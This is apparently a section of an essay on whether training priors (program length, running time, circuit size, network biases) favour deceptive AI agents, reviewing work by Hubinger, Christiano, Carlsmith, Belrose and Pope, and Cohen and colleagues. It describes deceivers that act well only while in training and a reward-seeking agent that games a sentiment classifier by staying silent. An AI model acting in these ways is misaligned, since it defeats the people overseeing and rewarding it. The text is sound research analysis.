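A deceptive agent has to do extra work, because it must reason its way from gold coins to good behaviour. A prior that also penalises running time might therefore favour honesty. Let B be the length of the training objective and G the length of the simplest long-term goal. Leaving out the parts that all the agents share, four designs compare as follows:

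| Design | Length | Extra work on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, stores the objective | B | None |
| Honest, works out the objective | A short reference | Working out the objective |
| Deceptive, works out the objective | G, plus a few instructions | Working out the objective and why to pursue it |
| Deceptive, stores the objective | B + G, plus a test for training | Checking whether it is still in training |

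A deceiver that stores the objective is longer and slower than an honest agent that stores it, so no mixture of penalties on length and running time favours the deceiver. A deceiver that works out the objective is slower than either honest design, but it may be far shorter than the honest agent that stores the objective. Which of these two is favoured then depends on how many computing steps carry the same penalty as one bit of program.

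Levin proposed adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so that each doubling of the time adds one bit. If working out the objective makes the agent 1,000 times slower, that adds about 10 bits, far less than the 9,900 it saves. A penalty of one bit for every 100 steps would be much harsher. A million extra steps would then add 10,000 bits, enough that the prior would favour the honest agent with a stored objective.

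A logarithmic penalty is also weak when both agents work out the objective. If reasoning about why it should comply makes the deceiver 10 per cent slower, its penalty rises by 0.14 bits, while having a simpler goal might save it about 50 bits.

Hubinger accepts that deceptive agents are slower but doubts that developers can penalise slowness strongly without hurting performance. He cites translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models able to fit the training data did worst on new data. He takes this as evidence that the patterns in real data are described by short programs rather than fast ones. The experiment doesn't separate shortness from speed very well, since a model with fewer parameters is also shorter to describe.

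### The smallest circuit

A prior could also penalise circuit size. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, so limiting the number of gates limits both what the circuit can store and how much it can compute on each input. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could ever be deceptive.

Hubinger gave a conditional proof that the smallest circuit that does well on a task could be deceptive. Suppose that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well on average searches for a good policy and then runs it, and that for one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy. A single task can combine the tasks by first picking one at random. Doing well on the combined task means doing well on average over the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for it. The circuit behaves deceptively whenever the random choice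 is the task for which the search finds a deceptive policy.

The proof is valid but shows less than it seems to. As critics noted, it uses no facts about deception and would work equally well for any other property of a circuit. It also doesn't use the assumption about searching, and needs only a set of tasks whose smallest circuit is deceptive on at least one of them. The converse is trivial, because a set can consist of one task. Hubinger therefore proved that two open questions are equivalent, without answering either.

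Critics also doubt the assumption about searching, which is meant to make the premise plausible. A small, fast circuit might already contain the policy that a search would find, so no search would be needed. Hubinger replies that a table of ready-made policies grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure stays the same size. That is a reasonable argument for large and varied sets of tasks, but it doesn't show that the policies the procedure finds would be deceptive.

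### Agents inside short programs

Christiano also argued in 2016 that agents could influence the Solomonoff prior. Mark Xu summarised the argument in 2020. Christiano's argument concerns beings that evolve inside a predictor's hypotheses, whereas Hubinger's concerns the goal of a trained agent.

Some short programs simulate a universe with simple laws for a very long time. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes. They could work out that people elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions, and that they can affect those decisions through whichever part of their universe the program prints. They would write correct predictions there to keep the program's weight high, then a false one when it served their purposes.

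Such a program competes with one that simulates our universe and prints, for example, the auditor's log. Both must specify some laws of physics and a place to read the output. Describing where the log is in our universe might take hundreds of bits. The inhabitants of the other universe can choose a place that is easy to describe and concentrate on predicting strings on which important decisions depend. Christiano argued that this might save more bits than going through another universe adds.

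Nobody knows the numbers needed to check this, such as how many bits it takes to specify a universe that produces such beings, and they also depend on the reference machine. The other program would also lose weight by predicting badly. If it starts with 1,000 times the weight of the honest program, it loses the whole lead the first time it gives the true outcome 1,000 times less probability than the honest program does. The danger remains if a single false prediction is enough to do harm. A large penalty for running time would probably remove it, since the program has to simulate the history of a universe.

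Carlsmith doubts that this kind of argument deserves much weight, if any, in judging trained models. It relies on a search over all programs with no limit on running time, and no real training process works like that.

### What trained networks favour

A neural network has a fixed number of weights and does a fixed amount of computing for each word or image it processes. Training adjusts those weights without comparing programs of different lengths. A simpler goal doesn't make the network smaller, so we need a separate reason to think that training favours it. Carlsmith's most convincing reason, in his view, is that a simpler goal frees weights for other useful tasks, but freeing 50 weights in a trillion would help very little.

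Networks also seem to favour simple functions before training begins. Chris Mingard and colleagues set the weights of small networks at random and recorded which function each network computed. Functions whose output tables compress well turned up more often. In related work, they found that training largely produces the same functions as random sampling would if one kept only the networks that fit the data. In 2025, they reported that, for yes-or-no functions, the bias is just strong enough to offset the exponentially larger number of complicated functions.

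These results support the general idea that networks are biased towards simplicity. But they measure the simplicity of a table of outputs, and an honest and a deceptive agent have the same table during training. The results therefore don't show whether the bias favours the honest agent or the deceptive one.

An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues comes closer to a test of goals. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and ignored the coin when the experimenters moved it. Running right was apparently the easier goal to learn, but putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to correct it. The agent wasn't capable of deception, though. A capable deceiver would go for the coin in those games too, so training on them wouldn't correct its goal.

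Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the known biases of neural networks count against deception. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a deceptive agent has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. This bias may make deception harder to learn, but it doesn't rule it out. Current models can respond strongly to small cues, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when one added line mentioned a benchmark.

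### Counting functions and counting programs

Belrose and Pope mainly target a related argument, discussed by Carlsmith, that training will probably produce a deceiver because many different goals would lead an agent to deceive its trainers and few would make it honest. They parody this by arguing that training should nearly always produce a network that has merely memorised its data, because nearly all functions that fit a set of training data give wrong answers everywhere else.

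Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^(99,999,008) functions get all 992 training problems right. The share of these functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary software to compute. Yet trained networks do learn to add. They conclude that one can't use the number of possibilities to infer what training will produce.

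Hubinger replies that one should count programs, or settings of the weights, instead of functions. A short program can have many versions that differ only in parts that do nothing. Suppose programs have 20,000 bits of space and the rule for addition takes 500. The other 19,500 bits can have any value, so there are 2^19,500 programs that add correctly. A program that adds correctly on the training problems and answers "0" to everything else must also encode which 992 of the 100 million problems were in the training set. This takes about 17,900 bits if the trainers chose the problems at random. With the 500 bits for addition, that leaves about 1,600 free bits, so there are only about 2^1,600 such programs. Counting programs thus correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

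In another parody, Belrose and Pope write that an argument from simplicity should also predict memorising, because a network that memorises its data can do something very simple on all other inputs. The network's behaviour on those other inputs can be simple, but by the same calculation the whole program is much longer, because it must also contain the memorised data.

Counting programs is nearly equivalent to preferring short ones, as Steven Byrnes pointed out in the discussion of the essay. A program that leaves its goal unspecified has spare bits, and almost any way of filling them gives it some goal. The count then favours deception only if the network stores its goal separately, so that one could change the goal without affecting the network's skills. Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks are like this. A system that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep information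 and skills that its actual task doesn't need, and training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They think a network learns many habits that depend on the context, and that its "goal" is only a convenient summary of them.

They put the probability that deception will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their objections weaken the arguments for deception but don't justify so low a figure. If nobody knows how training selects between agents that behave alike, nobody can be very confident that it will produce an honest one.

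*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. This probability has no definite value until one specifies how to draw the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

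A reader objected that friendly goals are rare under almost any way of counting. The author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution still produces animals with legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the less it resembles how developers train models.

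### A theorem about agents that imitate people

Cohen and colleagues prove a result that does apply to the Solomonoff prior itself. It concerns a common way of training language models. Developers train a base model to predict human text, then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for behaving too differently from the base model. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from earning rewards in ways that no person would.

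The distance is the relative entropy D(π‖ξ), the measure that Cachin used for stegotexts, where π is the agent's policy and ξ is the base model. It is the average amount of evidence, in bits, that the agent's actions give an observer that they came from π and not from ξ. In the theorem, ξ is a Solomonoff predictor that has seen a number of actions by trusted people. Let U be the utility function that the agent maximises, and let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now. For any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π with an expected utility above v and

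D(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ, where Δ is about K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(history)) + d.

Here ξ(history) is the probability that ξ assigns to everything so far. The constant d is the length of some code for searching through policies, and Cohen and colleagues expect d to be small.

The proof pairs each program ν in the mixture ξ with another program ν′ that copies ν until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The extra code takes Δ bits. The two programs make the same predictions before E, so data from before E cannot change their relative weights. At least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the mixture therefore predicts a switch to π after E, so following π can produce at most Δ bits of evidence against ξ.

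The term K(v·ξ(history)) appears because ξ is uncomputable. A program can approximate ξ only from below, and it needs the number v·ξ(history) to determine when it has found a good enough policy. Since v is adjustable, one can try to choose it so that this number has a short description.

The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or directly on how much human data the base model was trained on. Suppose Δ is 2,000 bits. An agent that may diverge by 0.01 bits per action can diverge by 10,000 bits over a million actions, which is more than Δ. It can therefore wait for something new and simple to happen and then switch to a nearly optimal policy, even if no person in the data would behave that way.

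More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so E has to be more complicated. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Each program that switches is Δ bits longer than the one it copies, so a simplicity prior gives it less weight. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such a prior favours deception. The danger comes from the reward-seeking agent, which can pick out a possibility to which the predictor assigns a very low but nonzero probability. That agent needn't have a concealed goal, since it openly maximises the utility function its developers gave it. The theorem also assumes without proof that nearly optimal behaviour is bad, which is plausible when the reward only roughly matches what people want.

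Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. An automatic classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. With a total allowance of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also removed the blank lines between turns to fit more replies into the conversation. It used most of its allowance in the first few turns, and staying silent after that used almost none.

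With 10 nats it behaved similarly, but less consistently. Ten nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The experimenters doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who remarks, "I didn't want to bother you." When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total allowance, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence, not just the divergence per word.

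The experiment supports the claim that a predictor allows simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether nearly optimal policies generally have short descriptions.

They propose a more cautious base model. It keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses about the people it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is in the set, an action that those people would never take gets probability zero, and no agent with a finite allowance can take it. These lowest probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, gives the underlying theory. Under its assumptions,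 over t steps the imitator's total divergence from the people it copies grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step falls towards zero, and requests for help become rarer. But the method is far too slow to run, and Cohen and colleagues don't know of a practical approximation that they would trust where a mistake could be catastrophic.
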